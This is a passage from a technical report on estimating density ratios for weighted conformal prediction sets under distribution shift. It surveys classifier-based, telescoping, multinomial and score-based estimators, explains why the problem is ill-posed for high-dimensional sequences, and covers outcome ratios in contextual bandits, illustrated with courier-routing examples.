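E_P[w²] = E_Q[w] ≥ exp(E_Q[log w]) = exp(KL).

At 20 nats, each effective case requires at least 485 million calibration cases, whatever the shape of the distributions. For a shift in the mean, the number is the square of that. No estimator can make reweighting practical at this distance, because these numbers apply even when the ratio is known exactly.

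With the exact ratio, the threshold would usually be infinite, and the analyst would know that the data were insufficient. A classifier that underestimates the large ratios can instead produce a finite prediction set that looks sound but lacks valid coverage. A better estimator can prevent this mistake, though it may not make the sets smaller.

### Least-squares and KL-based estimators

An analyst can also fit the ratio directly, without a classifier. Least-squares importance fitting, the method that Wang and Goel modified, usually estimates the ratio as a weighted sum of fixed bumps, each centred on a data point. Solving one set of linear equations gives the best weights, which makes the method very fast.

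With a single bump φ and a small penalty λ on large weights, the best weight is

(average of φ over target cases) / (average of φ² over source cases + λ).

If the bump is in a region with target cases and no source cases, the first term of the denominator is nearly zero, so the penalty almost entirely determines the estimated ratio.

The KL importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) finds the ratio ŵ that reweights the source distribution to match the target as closely as possible in KL divergence. It maximises the average of log ŵ over target cases, subject to ŵ averaging 1 over source cases. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes a log-linear version, where ŵ is exp(α·φ(x)) divided by its average over the source cases. The constraint then holds automatically, and the problem is convex.

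Convexity does not protect it from the density chasm. Take a single input with φ(x) = x, a standard normal source, and a target whose mean is higher. The objective becomes

α · (average target x) − log(average of exp(αx) over source cases).

As α grows, the second term grows no faster than α times the largest source value, so if the average target value exceeds the largest source value, the objective rises without limit and the fitted weights concentrate on a single source case. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is about 3.9, so the method breaks down at a KL divergence of roughly 7.4 nats. Logistic regression still has a finite solution there because the two samples overlap. For large n, the largest draw is near √(2 ln n) and the method breaks down near ln n nats, so here too the sample size has to grow exponentially with the divergence.

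Rhodes and colleagues repeated their one-parameter example with a KL-based loss and with a least-squares loss from the literature on generative adversarial networks, which is applied to a classifier's probabilities, unlike the least-squares method above. Both losses were almost flat over a wide range of c, and their minima were far from the true value. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) also tried a method by Kato and Teshima that is meant to stop direct estimators from overfitting. It estimated the divergence as 1.6 nats when the true value was 100.

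KLIEP has done poorly on easier problems too. Choi and colleagues used it to correct for biased sampling in two small datasets, on blood donors and on wine, and found that the reweighted classifiers were no more accurate than unweighted ones. They cite several earlier studies with the same outcome.

Changing the denominator can make the estimation stable. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a relative ratio, r, which divides the density of one distribution by that of an equal mixture of both and so can never exceed 2. For two normal distributions with means 8 apart, the ordinary estimated ratio gave a badly wrong measure of their difference, while the relative ratio gave almost exactly the right one. But r is twice the probability that an ideal classifier would give, so recovering w requires computing r/(2 − r), which turns tiny errors in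 r near 2 into enormous errors in w.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They build a chain of intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between the target p₀ and the source p_m, and write

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m).

For continuous data, they pair a random target case x₀ with a random source case x_m and mix them:

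x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x₀ + α_k · x_m,

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. A separate classifier, called a bridge, then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring waymarks. The bridges share most of one neural network, and the product of their ratios is the final estimate.

The ratio is much easier to estimate over short steps because, for a shift in the mean, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If a shift of 20 nats is split into ten equal steps, each step covers a tenth of the distance and has a hundredth of the divergence, or 0.2 nats. A classifier can estimate the ratio for a step that small from a modest sample.

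In the one-parameter example, telescoping with 100 cases was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. For correlated normal distributions in up to 320 dimensions, a single classifier became severely inaccurate when the true divergence exceeded 20 nats, but telescoping stayed accurate up to 80. Telescoping also worked for grids of handwritten characters, where the divergence was about 35 nats.

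However, a referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), pointed out that the relative errors of the bridges should add up when the bridges are multiplied. More waymarks make each bridge more accurate but also add more terms. Ten bridges that each overstate their ratio by 10% overstate the product by a factor of 2.6. In Rhodes and colleagues' experiment with images of handwritten digits, results hardly changed between 5 and 30 waymarks, so the accumulation may be mild in practice, though they had no theory to predict when.

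A more serious weakness is that the analyst trains each bridge on cases from one region and applies it to cases in another. In the ten-step example, the bridge nearest the target learns from cases around the target mean, but weighted conformal prediction evaluates it at calibration cases around the source mean, more than six standard deviations away. A small error in slope becomes a large error over that distance, and a neural network may not extrapolate sensibly at all. Rhodes and colleagues noticed the mismatch but did not find it a problem in their experiments. Srivastava and colleagues did find it a problem when they used two narrow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and three waymarks between them. Each bridge was accurate on its own training distributions, but several were wrong at the two ends, and so was their product.

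### Mapping the data to features first

Choi and colleagues transform the data instead of changing the classifier. They train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that maps complicated data to a standard normal distribution, on a mixture of source and target cases. They then pass both samples through the flow and estimate the density ratio between the transformed samples. This ratio applies to the original data without correction because an invertible map scales both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels.

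This improved several practical results. In one experiment they wanted a generative model of handwritten digits to produce only 0s and 7s, though they had trained it on 1s and 2s as well. When they resampled its output using ratios from the feature space, 86% of the images were of the right digits, compared with 75% for ratios from the raw images and 72% without weights. (These figures are for the largest target dataset they tried.)

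The flow puts the points in a more compact space, which can make the ratio easier for a network to learn. But it leaves the ratio at every case the same, so it can't reduce the KL divergence or change the bound on the effective sample size. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar objection, and in their tests the method failed as badly as an ordinary classifier, sometimes worse. A feature map that discards information can reduce the divergence, but then the ratio of the features may differ from the ratio of the original cases. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the flow can be hard to train if no suitable one is available.

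### Multinomial classification

Srivastava and colleagues' own remedy keeps the intermediate distributions but drops the chain. (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann are among its authors, so it is partly a revision of their earlier method.) The analyst adds one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both the source and the target, and trains a single classifier to say which of all these distributions a case came from. The classifier computes a score h for each class, and the log density ratio is

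log w(x) = h_target(x) − h_source(x).

The method trains one classifier on all the regions at once instead of multiplying separately trained ratios. In the one-dimensional tests, a single Cauchy distribution was enough as the auxiliary distribution. It looks like a normal distribution but has far heavier tails, so some of its cases fall between the two samples and others fall beyond them.

The table shows some of their estimates of the KL divergence, in nats. The one-dimensional distributions differ in mean and width. The higher-dimensional ones differ in their correlations, and sometimes also in their means.

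| Test | True value | Ordinary classifier | Telescoping | Features first | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 14 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 9 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

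The ordinary classifier never estimates a divergence above 29 nats, however far apart the distributions are. Telescoping does well when the means are equal but loses much of its advantage when they differ. The multinomial estimates are the closest in every test except the 320-dimensional one with equal means, where telescoping is slightly closer. But an error of 20 nats in a divergence of 100 means that the individual ratios are off by an average factor of e²⁰. That error would ruin a weighted quantile unless it were nearly the same for every case.

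These tests also suited the method because its scores were quadratic functions of the inputs, which is the correct form for normal distributions. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced one or both distributions with heavier-tailed ones, for which quadratic scores are wrong, the estimates stayed within about 10% of the truth. This is encouraging, but the replacements were still smooth distributions with a single peak. Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on the estimation error, and they say the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the results.

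### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work takes the number of waymarks to infinity. If p_t is a continuous path of distributions from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1, then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(x) dt.

A neural network learns the integrand, called the time score, from samples along the path. Earlier versions had to evaluate the network at many values of t and integrate the results numerically to get the ratio for one case. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the time score as a sum of terms h_k(x)·g_k(t). The integrals of the g_k can be computed in advance, so a single evaluation of the network gives the ratio.

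The one-step method took about 37 seconds on two sets of small photographs, compared with 284 for DRE-∞, which introduced time scores. On five tabular datasets, its best versions also modelled the data better than DRE-∞ and a newer method, even when those used far more evaluations. The older methods sometimes got worse with more steps, which suggests the numerical integration was unstable. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) offers another way to avoid numerical solvers and lets the user choose the number of steps.

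These gains in speed, and often in accuracy, do not prove that the density-chasm problem is solved. Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that every density on the path stays above some positive constant everywhere, which rules out distributions with a gap between them.

In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) prove that some of the difficulty is unavoidable for procedures that estimate an average log ratio with a confidence interval valid for any distribution. Suppose the KL divergence is 100 nats and the analyst has 10,000 target cases. Even with exact values of both densities, a 99% interval must be at least 100 − 2 ln 10,000, or about 82 nats, wide in at least 92% of samples. Ten times as many cases would reduce this minimum by only 4.6 nats.

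Telescoping and multinomial classification can still give accurate estimates at 80 or 200 nats, probably because they don't have to guarantee accuracy. They succeed when the bridges or scores have a suitable form, as in the tests with normal distributions, but an analyst with only the samples has no general way to confirm that the form is suitable.

Amalanshu and colleagues propose bending the path so that it passes through the distribution where the ratio will be used, which directly addresses the mismatch between training and use. They compared telescoping, multinomial, time-score and flow-based estimators with and without the change, on simulated data, compressed images of digits, numerical summaries of encyclopaedia articles, and the paths of a pendulum under different control policies. The bent path usually reduced the error, often most where the distributions were furthest apart. There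 were exceptions, such as one flow-based estimator on the pendulum at about 12 nats. The new paths also add settings to tune. The comparison does not include Chen and colleagues' one-step method, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches is more accurate.

### Mixing two sequences

Most of these remedies require mixing two cases. An analyst can add 70% of one airfoil measurement to 30% of another, but cannot do this with two sentences or two proteins. In the test on encyclopaedia articles, Amalanshu and colleagues first turned each text into 64 numbers, then estimated the ratio between distributions of those numbers.

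For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues use dimension-wise mixing, in which a waymark takes some positions from one sample and the rest from the other. This suited their grids of characters because they had drawn each character independently, so replacing one still left an ordinary grid.

The words in a sentence depend on each other. Splicing the first half of "The parcel arrived yesterday" onto the second half of "Both drivers have left" gives "The parcel have left", which a competent language model is unlikely to write. A classifier can easily tell such a sentence from a real one, so the waymark replaces one gap with two. If both policies write fluent text, the spliced sentences can be further from each policy than the policies are from each other. Choosing the auxiliary distribution for multinomial classification is no easier. A uniform distribution over all strings of words overlaps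 with every policy in principle, but nearly all its samples are gibberish.

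## Sequences too numerous to sample twice: why the problem is ill-posed

A density ratio can be impossible to estimate from any sample that anyone could collect, even when the two distributions are so close that the ratio never exceeds 2. This happens when possible actions far outnumber samples and nothing ties the ratio at one action to the ratio at another. Prinster and colleagues call the task ill-posed, a term whose precise mathematical meaning helps to explain what an analyst has to assume before estimation can work.

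### An equation that the analyst knows only roughly

A problem is ill-posed if it fails at least one of Jacques Hadamard's three conditions: a solution exists, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data.

Vapnik, Braga and Izmailov (2013), in *Constructive Setting of the Density Ratio Estimation Problem and its Rigorous Solution*, wrote the search for the ratio as an equation. Let F_P(x) be the probability that a source input is at most x, and F_Q(x) the same probability for a target input. These are the cumulative distribution functions of P and Q. Weighting the source distribution by w gives the target distribution, so

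∫_{−∞}^{x} w(t) dF_P(t) = F_Q(x) for every x.

The analyst must solve for the function w without knowing F_P or F_Q, so F_P and F_Q are each replaced with a step function that rises a little at every observed input.

After that replacement, the equation usually has no exact solution. Its left side can rise only at source inputs and its right side only at target inputs, and with continuous data the two samples have no inputs in common. Even if a solution existed, it would not be unique, because the equation does not use the values of w between the source inputs. Knowing the two distribution functions exactly would remove both of these defects but not the lack of continuity.

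Suppose the source distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the target density is 1 + sin(200πx). This is also the ratio, and it swings between 0 and 2 a hundred times. The target distribution function is

F_Q(x) = x + (1 − cos(200πx))/(200π),

which never differs from the source distribution function by more than 1/(100π), or about 0.003. Multiplying the frequency by ten reduces the difference to 0.0003 and leaves the swings in the ratio as large as before. A change in F_Q can therefore be as small as one likes and still go with a large change in w.

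With 10,000 target inputs, the largest gap between the step function and the true distribution function is typically about 0.009, which is enough to hide a difference of 0.003. Vapnik and colleagues quote an inequality under which the chance of a gap above ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). By this bound, it takes about 180,000 inputs to be 95% sure that the sampling error is smaller than the difference.

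An analyst who suspected this particular ripple would need far less data. The average of sin(200πx) over 100 inputs would be near 0.5 under the target and near 0 without a shift, a difference of about seven standard errors. So the samples contain the information, but the analyst has to know which of infinitely many possible ripples to check.

The ripple's effect on prediction sets depends on where the model errs. If its error rate varies slowly with x, the peaks and troughs of the ratio average out and coverage hardly changes. But if the sets miss 10% of source outcomes, all at inputs near the peaks, they miss almost 20% of target outcomes.

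### What regularisation assumes

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proposed the standard remedy, regularisation, in the 1960s. The analyst stops looking for an exact solution and instead picks the function w that minimises

(squared gap between the two sides of the equation) + γ · Ω(w),

where Ω(w) measures how rough w is and γ sets how much roughness counts. The true ratio must have a finite Ω, and the functions with Ω below any given limit must form what mathematicians call a compact set. Such a set cannot contain an endless supply of ripples with the same height and ever higher frequencies, and it was this supply that made the solution unstable. The small penalty in least-squares importance fitting does a similar job.

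Suppose Ω is the average squared slope, which is zero for a constant ratio and about 200,000 for the ripple in the example. Including the ripple improves the fit by only about 0.000004, so the method removes more than half of the ripple's height unless γ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This is useful if the ripple is an accident of sampling, but the method also flattens a real ripple and returns a ratio close to 1.

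Vapnik and colleagues prove that the regularised estimate converges to the true ratio if that ratio is continuous and of bounded variation, and if γ shrinks to zero more slowly than one over the smaller sample size. This guarantee concerns the limit of unlimited data and gives no sample size that suffices for every such ratio.

The first step is to estimate the distribution functions. An inequality that Vapnik and colleagues give for several inputs implies that the sample needed to estimate one to a given accuracy grows only roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The second step, recovering the density ratio from the distribution functions, becomes much harder as inputs are added.

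### The price of each extra input

Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, work out this tradeoff. Their method estimates the ratio at a point x by fitting a polynomial to the ratio within a ball of radius h around x. In the simplest version, the polynomial is a constant and the estimate is the share of target inputs that fall near x divided by the share of source inputs that do, with nearer inputs weighted more heavily.

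A small ball catches few inputs, so the estimate is noisy. A large ball averages over places where the ratio differs. For d inputs per case, n source cases and m target cases, and leaving out a term that quickly becomes negligible, Holzmann and Meister bound the expected squared error by a constant times

1/(n·hᵈ) + 1/(m·hᵈ) + h²ˢ.

The first two terms are the noise, since n·hᵈ is proportional to the number of source cases in the ball. The third is the error from averaging, where s measures the smoothness of the ratio. A ratio whose slope changes at a bounded rate has s = 2.

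With the best choice of h, the error is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is now the smaller of the two sample sizes. This is also the standard rate for estimating a single density. Holzmann and Meister show that no method can improve on it for all ratios of the same smoothness, because the ratio equals the target density when the source distribution is uniform. Estimating the ratio is therefore at least as hard as estimating a density. The same argument with a uniform target applies to the source sample, so a large sample from one policy can't make up for a small sample from the other.

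When s = 2, halving the error takes 4 × 2^(d/2) times as much data. The averaging error is proportional to h², so halving it means shrinking the radius by a factor of √2, which reduces the ball's volume by a factor of 2^(d/2). Halving the noise requires four times as many cases inside this smaller ball as there were in the original one.

| Inputs | Growth in the sample to halve the error |
|---|---|
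| 1 | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 23 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

Smoother ratios require less additional data. For general smoothness s, the factor is 2^(2 + d/s), so a ratio with s = 50 would need only 16 times the data even with 100 inputs. But to exploit that smoothness, Holzmann and Meister's method has to fit polynomials of degree 49 in 100 variables. Each has about 10⁴⁰ coefficients, and fitting it requires at least that many source cases within the ball.

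These rates are worst cases over all ratios of a given smoothness, and they require only the ratio to be smooth. The two densities can be arbitrarily jagged if the jaggedness is common to both, because it cancels in the ratio. Holzmann and Meister prove that, under their assumptions, the ratio can be estimated at the standard rate even though neither density can be reliably estimated on its own. This is a good argument for estimating the ratio directly.

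### Two policies that no sample can tell apart

Smoothness has a meaning only if there is a distance between inputs, and nearby inputs help only if they have similar ratios. Similar sequences can have very different ratios. Suppose the old policy generates sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and each of the 32³² (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) possible sequences is equally likely. The new policy generates only half of these sequences, again with equal probability, and there is no pattern to which half. The density ratio is 2 for sequences in that half and 0 for the rest.

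This shift is mild by the measures used earlier to predict trouble. The KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than the 0.83 nats between the courier firm's two routing policies and far too small to create a density chasm. With the exact ratio, the effective sample size would be about half the actual size.

The analyst has only a sample from each policy, not the exact ratio. As long as no sequence appears twice, the data are a list of distinct sequences. Every such list is equally likely whether the new policy is identical to the old one or restricted to a randomly chosen half of the sequences. The data therefore carry no information about whether the policy has changed, and even the best classifier can only guess.

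The same sequence is very unlikely to be sampled twice. If nothing has changed, the chance of a repeat among k samples is roughly k² divided by twice the number of sequences, and favouring half of the sequences can at most double it. The chance is below 10⁻²⁴ for a trillion samples and under 1% even for 10²³.

The analyst can detect the change only by counting repeated sequences, which are twice as frequent under the new policy because it samples from half as many sequences. This would take a few times 10²⁴ samples, or on the order of a hundred million years at a billion samples a second. It would also show only whether the two distributions are equal, which is easier than determining whether a particular calibration sequence belongs to the favoured half. To determine that with 95% confidence, the analyst would have to draw about 2 × 10⁴⁸ samples from the new policy and check whether the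 sequence appears.

Suppose that each sequence has a fixed outcome, and that the prediction sets miss the outcome for 10% of all sequences, again without any pattern. If the new policy chose its half without regard to these failures, coverage would stay at about 90%. If its half includes all of them, they make up 20% of the sequences it generates, and coverage falls to 80%. The calibration data look the same in both cases, because they contain only the old policy's outcomes, and the sets miss 10% of those. The harmful case is plausible because an optimised policy often favours actions that a model has overrated.

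A well-regularised classifier would assign a probability of one half, and so a ratio of 1, to every unseen sequence. Weighted conformal prediction would then return the ordinary threshold. With equal samples from both policies, the classifier's log loss would be 0.69 nats, compared with 0.48 for a classifier that could identify the favoured half. Mittal and Gupta's coverage penalty depends on this difference, but nothing in the data would show that a loss below 0.69 was possible.

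Computer scientists have proved related results for domain adaptation, which means using source data to learn a predictor that will work on target data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) describe pairs of tasks whose training inputs look identical, although reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly harms it in the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) find that the samples must be large but can consist mostly of target inputs without outcomes, which are often easy to obtain. Limiting the density ratio does not remove the difficulty, because the hardness theorems already assume both covariate shift and such a limit, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

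*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that the much-cited hardness proof covers only an unfair subclass of problems, in which the inputs are so numerous and unrelated that learning would be hopeless even without a shift. This objection seems right about learning a predictor, but it does not apply to prediction sets. Without a shift, prediction sets would cover 90% of outcomes however bad the model was, so the loss of ten percentage points in coverage comes entirely from the shift.

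### A guarantee that has to hold for every shift

Could a cleverer method detect its own ignorance and widen the sets just enough? Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove that for continuous data the answer is no. They consider methods that promise, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data the analyst happens to draw, that the sets miss at most a share ε of target outcomes. The method must keep this promise for every covariate shift with overlap. Then, whatever the actual distribution, almost every possible outcome y satisfies

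probability that the set leaves out y ≤ ε + δ,

where the probability is over the data and a random target input.

With ε and δ both at 5%, almost every conceivable outcome must be in the set at least 90% of the time. The courier firm's sets would have to include delivery times around 40 minutes at least that often, and also times around 40 years, so they would meet the guarantee but be useless.

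Two numerical inputs can agree to twenty decimal places and still have different outcomes, and a new policy may favour inputs with different digits from the twenty-first place onwards. This is formally a covariate shift, since the outcome still depends on the exact input in the same way. But no sample of realistic size would reveal the pattern, so it would look to the analyst as if the outcomes had changed for no reason. A method that is valid for every covariate shift must therefore remain valid under almost any change in the outcomes. Qiu and colleagues make this step rigorous with a theorem by Shah and Peters on the difficulty of testing conditional independence.

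The theorem is consistent with the guarantees for weighted conformal prediction, because Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the ratio, and Lei and Candès's bound subtracts a penalty whose size the analyst doesn't know. The theorem doesn't cover the 32-symbol sequences, since they form a finite set, but the counting argument leads to much the same conclusion for them.

There is one simple way out, which is to know a limit on the ratio. If w never exceeds B, then

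target miss rate = E_P[w · miss] ≤ B · (source miss rate),

where "miss" is 1 if the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. In the sequence example B is 2, so ordinary sets calibrated at 95% keep at least 90% coverage under the new policy, even though nobody can estimate the ratio. Qiu and colleagues' theorem escapes this objection because it allows ratios of any size. The trick is expensive for larger limits. With B = 1,000, 90% coverage requires sets calibrated at 99.99%, and a finite threshold then takes at least 9,999 calibration points. And the limit has to come from knowledge of the policies, because the samples cannot establish it.

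Qiu and colleagues settle for a guarantee that becomes accurate as the sample grows, and they also assume that the ratio is bounded. Their sets achieved the intended coverage in several experiments, including one on HIV risk in South Africa, where the source data came from urban and rural communities and the target was communities on the edges of towns. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) also relies on large samples.

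The requirement of a "large" sample is hard to meet when there are many input variables. The shortfall in Qiu and colleagues' confidence level is typically of the order of n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of two estimation errors, where n is the sample size. One error is for the ratio and the other is for the probability of a miss at each input. If both functions have smoothness s and the analyst estimates them at the standard rate, this expression shrinks as n grows only when s is greater than d/2, where d is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, s must be above 50.

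### When structure makes the ratio estimable

The random half is a worst case, and real policies are rarely that irregular. A courier's software or a program that proposes molecules follows rules, and if the analyst can write down the form of those rules, the number of unknowns may fall sharply.

The exponential family is a broad class of distributions in which this happens. Each member has a density proportional to exp(θ·f(x)), where f(x) is a list of features and θ a list of coefficients. As Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, the ratio of two members with the same features is

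w(x) ∝ exp((θ_Q − θ_P)·f(x)),

so only the difference between the coefficients matters, and any coefficient that stayed the same drops out.

Suppose each policy picks the 32 symbols of a sequence independently, and the new policy changes only how often each symbol appears at each position. The log ratio is then a sum of one term per position, with 32 × 31 = 992 unknown coefficients. A few tens of thousands of samples could be enough to estimate them reasonably well if the changes are moderate. Allowing any two positions to interact adds about 477,000 coefficients, and allowing every combination to interact brings the number back to 10⁴⁸.

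More data won't help if the analyst leaves out the features that matter. For example, a random half of all sequences contains each symbol at each position almost exactly as often as the full set does, so the model with 992 coefficients would estimate nearly all of them as zero and return a ratio of 1.

Even if the model is correct, a few corrupted target points far from the source data can push the estimated ratio towards infinity, as Liu and colleagues point out. They propose ignoring a chosen share of the target points, those with the largest fitted ratios, but warn against doing this where a very large ratio may be a genuine finding. That warning applies to prediction sets, because trimming could reduce coverage in the same way as clipping did for the robot arm.

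Another kind of structure is low intrinsic dimension, where the data have many inputs but lie close to a surface with few dimensions. Points on a spiral drawn on paper have two coordinates, but the distance along the curve is enough to locate any of them. If 100 inputs vary in only five directions, the number of cases within a distance h of a point shrinks like h⁵ rather than h¹⁰⁰. The same balance between noise and averaging then suggests that halving the error takes about 23 times the data instead of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times. *Lipschitz Density-Ratios, Structured Data, and Data-driven Tuning* (Kpotufe, 2017) derives convergence rates for such structured high-dimensional data.

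*High-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation with Extensions to Approximate Likelihood Computation* (Izbicki, Lee and Schafer, 2014) introduces an estimator that uses the surface without having to find it first. It starts with a kernel, a function that is near 1 for two similar inputs and near 0 for two distant ones, and evaluates it for every pair of source inputs. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix give a series of functions ψ₁, ψ₂, and so on, which oscillate along the region where the data lie and are ordered from smoothest to least smooth. If the data lie on a spiral, the functions vary along the curve rather than across the empty space between its arms.

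The ratio is a weighted sum of these waves, w = Σ βⱼψⱼ. Since the waves are orthonormal under the source distribution,

βⱼ = E_P[w(X)ψⱼ(X)] = E_Q[ψⱼ(X)],

so the analyst estimates each coefficient by averaging ψⱼ over the target inputs. The estimator keeps the first J terms and replaces negative values with zero. Dropping the later waves is a form of regularisation, with J in the role of γ. It would erase the ripple of the earlier example just as surely if J were small.

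Izbicki and colleagues compared their estimator with five others on data from a galaxy survey, where the task was to predict a galaxy's redshift (how far its light has stretched on the way here) from ten measurements of its light. Redshifts are hard to obtain for faint galaxies, so the galaxies with known redshifts are not typical of the rest. With 5,000 galaxies of each kind, the new estimator had the lowest estimated error, ahead of least-squares importance fitting, KLIEP and a method that reduces the dimension first. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other did so badly that Izbicki and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The estimated source density was close to zero at many galaxies, which made the ratio infinite.

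Ten inputs is still a small number. Since nobody knows the true ratio for galaxies, Izbicki and colleagues could estimate each method's error only up to an unknown constant. These estimates are enough to rank the methods, but they don't show whether the best one is accurate enough for 90% coverage.

The estimator can also handle discrete data with a suitable kernel, and Izbicki and colleagues mention one for genetic variants. For sequences, the kernel's usefulness depends largely on whether it treats two sequences as similar when the new policy does. A kernel that counts matching symbols suits a policy that has changed a few symbol frequencies, but it is useless for one that now avoids every sequence that fails some intricate test, because changing one symbol can turn a pass into a failure.

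An analyst can check part of such an assumption. If a fitted ratio predicts held-out samples better than a constant ratio, it has captured a real difference between the policies, but no such check can show that it has captured the whole difference. Suppose the new policy produces one symbol more often at the fifth position and also never produces a random half of all sequences. A classifier will quickly detect the first change, and its log loss on new samples will improve. It cannot detect the second change, which can still lower coverage from 90% to about 80%.

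## Contextual bandits: the action ratio is known but the outcome ratio is not

In a contextual bandit, a policy chooses one action for each context, and one outcome follows. For example, a website recommends a page to a visitor and records whether the visitor finds it useful. Because there is only one decision and the distribution of contexts is the same under both policies, the density ratio for a context, action and outcome together is the action ratio, π_new(a | x)/π_old(a | x). An analyst who has both policies can compute this ratio.

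The action ratio is all the analyst needs if the forecast comes after the policy has chosen its action. But people often want a forecast earlier, before they try the new policy at all. A hospital might ask what outcomes to expect for a patient if a new, partly random policy sets the dose. The input is then the context alone, and the distribution of outcomes is an average over actions:

P_new(y | x) = Σ_a π_new(a | x) · P(y | x, a).

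The same formula with π_old gives P_old(y | x). This is the reverse of covariate shift, because the contexts keep their distribution and the outcomes for a given context change. The density ratio for a context and an outcome, or outcome ratio for short, is

w(x, y) = Σ_a π_new(a | x) P(y | x, a) / Σ_a π_old(a | x) P(y | x, a).

P(y | x, a) is inside both sums, so it doesn't cancel. Computing the outcome ratio therefore requires a model of outcomes even when both policies are known.

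### Parcels that arrive before noon

Suppose the courier firm wants to predict, as soon as an order comes in, whether the parcel will arrive before noon. The action ratios are still 0.25 for route A and 4 for route B, since the new software reverses the old 80/20 split. The share of parcels that arrive before noon is 10% on route A and 70% on route B.

Under the old software, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22% of parcels arrive before noon. Under the new software, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 58% do. The outcome ratios are therefore 0.58/0.22 ≈ 2.6 for early parcels and 0.42/0.78 ≈ 0.54 for late ones.

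Now suppose the firm wrongly believes that only 50% of parcels on route B arrive before noon. It would calculate outcome ratios of 0.42/0.18 = 2.3 and 0.58/0.82 = 0.71. If it applies these to its old records, early parcels get 48% of the total weight, ten percentage points less than their true share under the new software, so prediction sets could lose up to ten points of coverage. The faulty model alone is further off, predicting that 42% of parcels will be early. Reweighting does better because it starts from recorded outcomes and uses the model only to adjust their weights.

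The outcome ratio also varies less than the action ratio, because it is the average action ratio among old cases with the same context and outcome. Of the early parcels under the old software, 36% went by A and 64% by B, so their outcome ratio is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 4, or about 2.6. Averaging lowers the mean squared ratio from 3.25 to 1.76, which raises the effective sample size from 31% of the sample to 57%.

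### From an outcome model to a prediction set

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) uses the outcome ratio to calibrate prediction sets. The analyst first fits a model of outcomes on training data, and a model of the old policy if nobody recorded its probabilities. To estimate the ratio at a context x and outcome y, the analyst draws several hundred actions from each policy, averages the modelled probability of y over each group of actions, and divides the new policy's average by the old policy's.

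These ratios weight the calibration scores. The test point's weight is harder to compute because it depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The analyst therefore computes a separate threshold for each candidate outcome on a grid and keeps the candidates whose scores don't exceed their thresholds.

The coverage guarantee holds in full when the ratios are exact, but estimated ratios lower the guaranteed coverage by the penalty that Lei and Candès derived. Taufiq and colleagues show that this penalty is at most Γ² − 1 if the modelled probability of every outcome is within a factor Γ of the truth. A model that is never off by more than 5% could therefore lower coverage by about ten percentage points.

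If the outcome model overstates the probability of an outcome by the same factor for every action, the factor cancels in the ratio. A wrong model can therefore produce exactly the right ratios, although prediction sets built directly from that model would be wrong.

The method can also use more of the data. When the new policy always takes the same action, Lei and Candès calibrate only on cases with that action. If the new software sent every parcel by B, they would discard all trips on A. Weighting by the outcome ratio, which would be 3.2 for early parcels and 0.38 for late ones, would use every trip. In simulations, Taufiq and colleagues found that this made coverage vary less between calibration samples, especially small ones. But trips on A contain no direct evidence about B, so the extra precision depends on the outcome model being right.

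### Tests with four and five actions

Their first simulation had four actions. The old policy gave one action a probability of 0.1 and the other three 0.3 each, and the context determined which action was the rare one. The new policy that differed most from the old one gave this rare action a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, so the action ratio was 7 for the rare action and 1/3 for the others.

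With 5,000 calibration cases, ordinary 90% sets covered 85% of outcomes under this new policy. Weighting by the estimated outcome ratio raised coverage to 91% and made the sets 11% wider, while weighting by the true ratio gave 90% coverage. Intervals taken directly from the outcome model covered only 87%, which supports reweighting.

Taufiq and colleagues also tried calibrating each action separately and taking the union of the four sets. This method needs no density ratio, but it doesn't account for how often the new policy takes each action. Its sets covered 96% of outcomes and were even wider.

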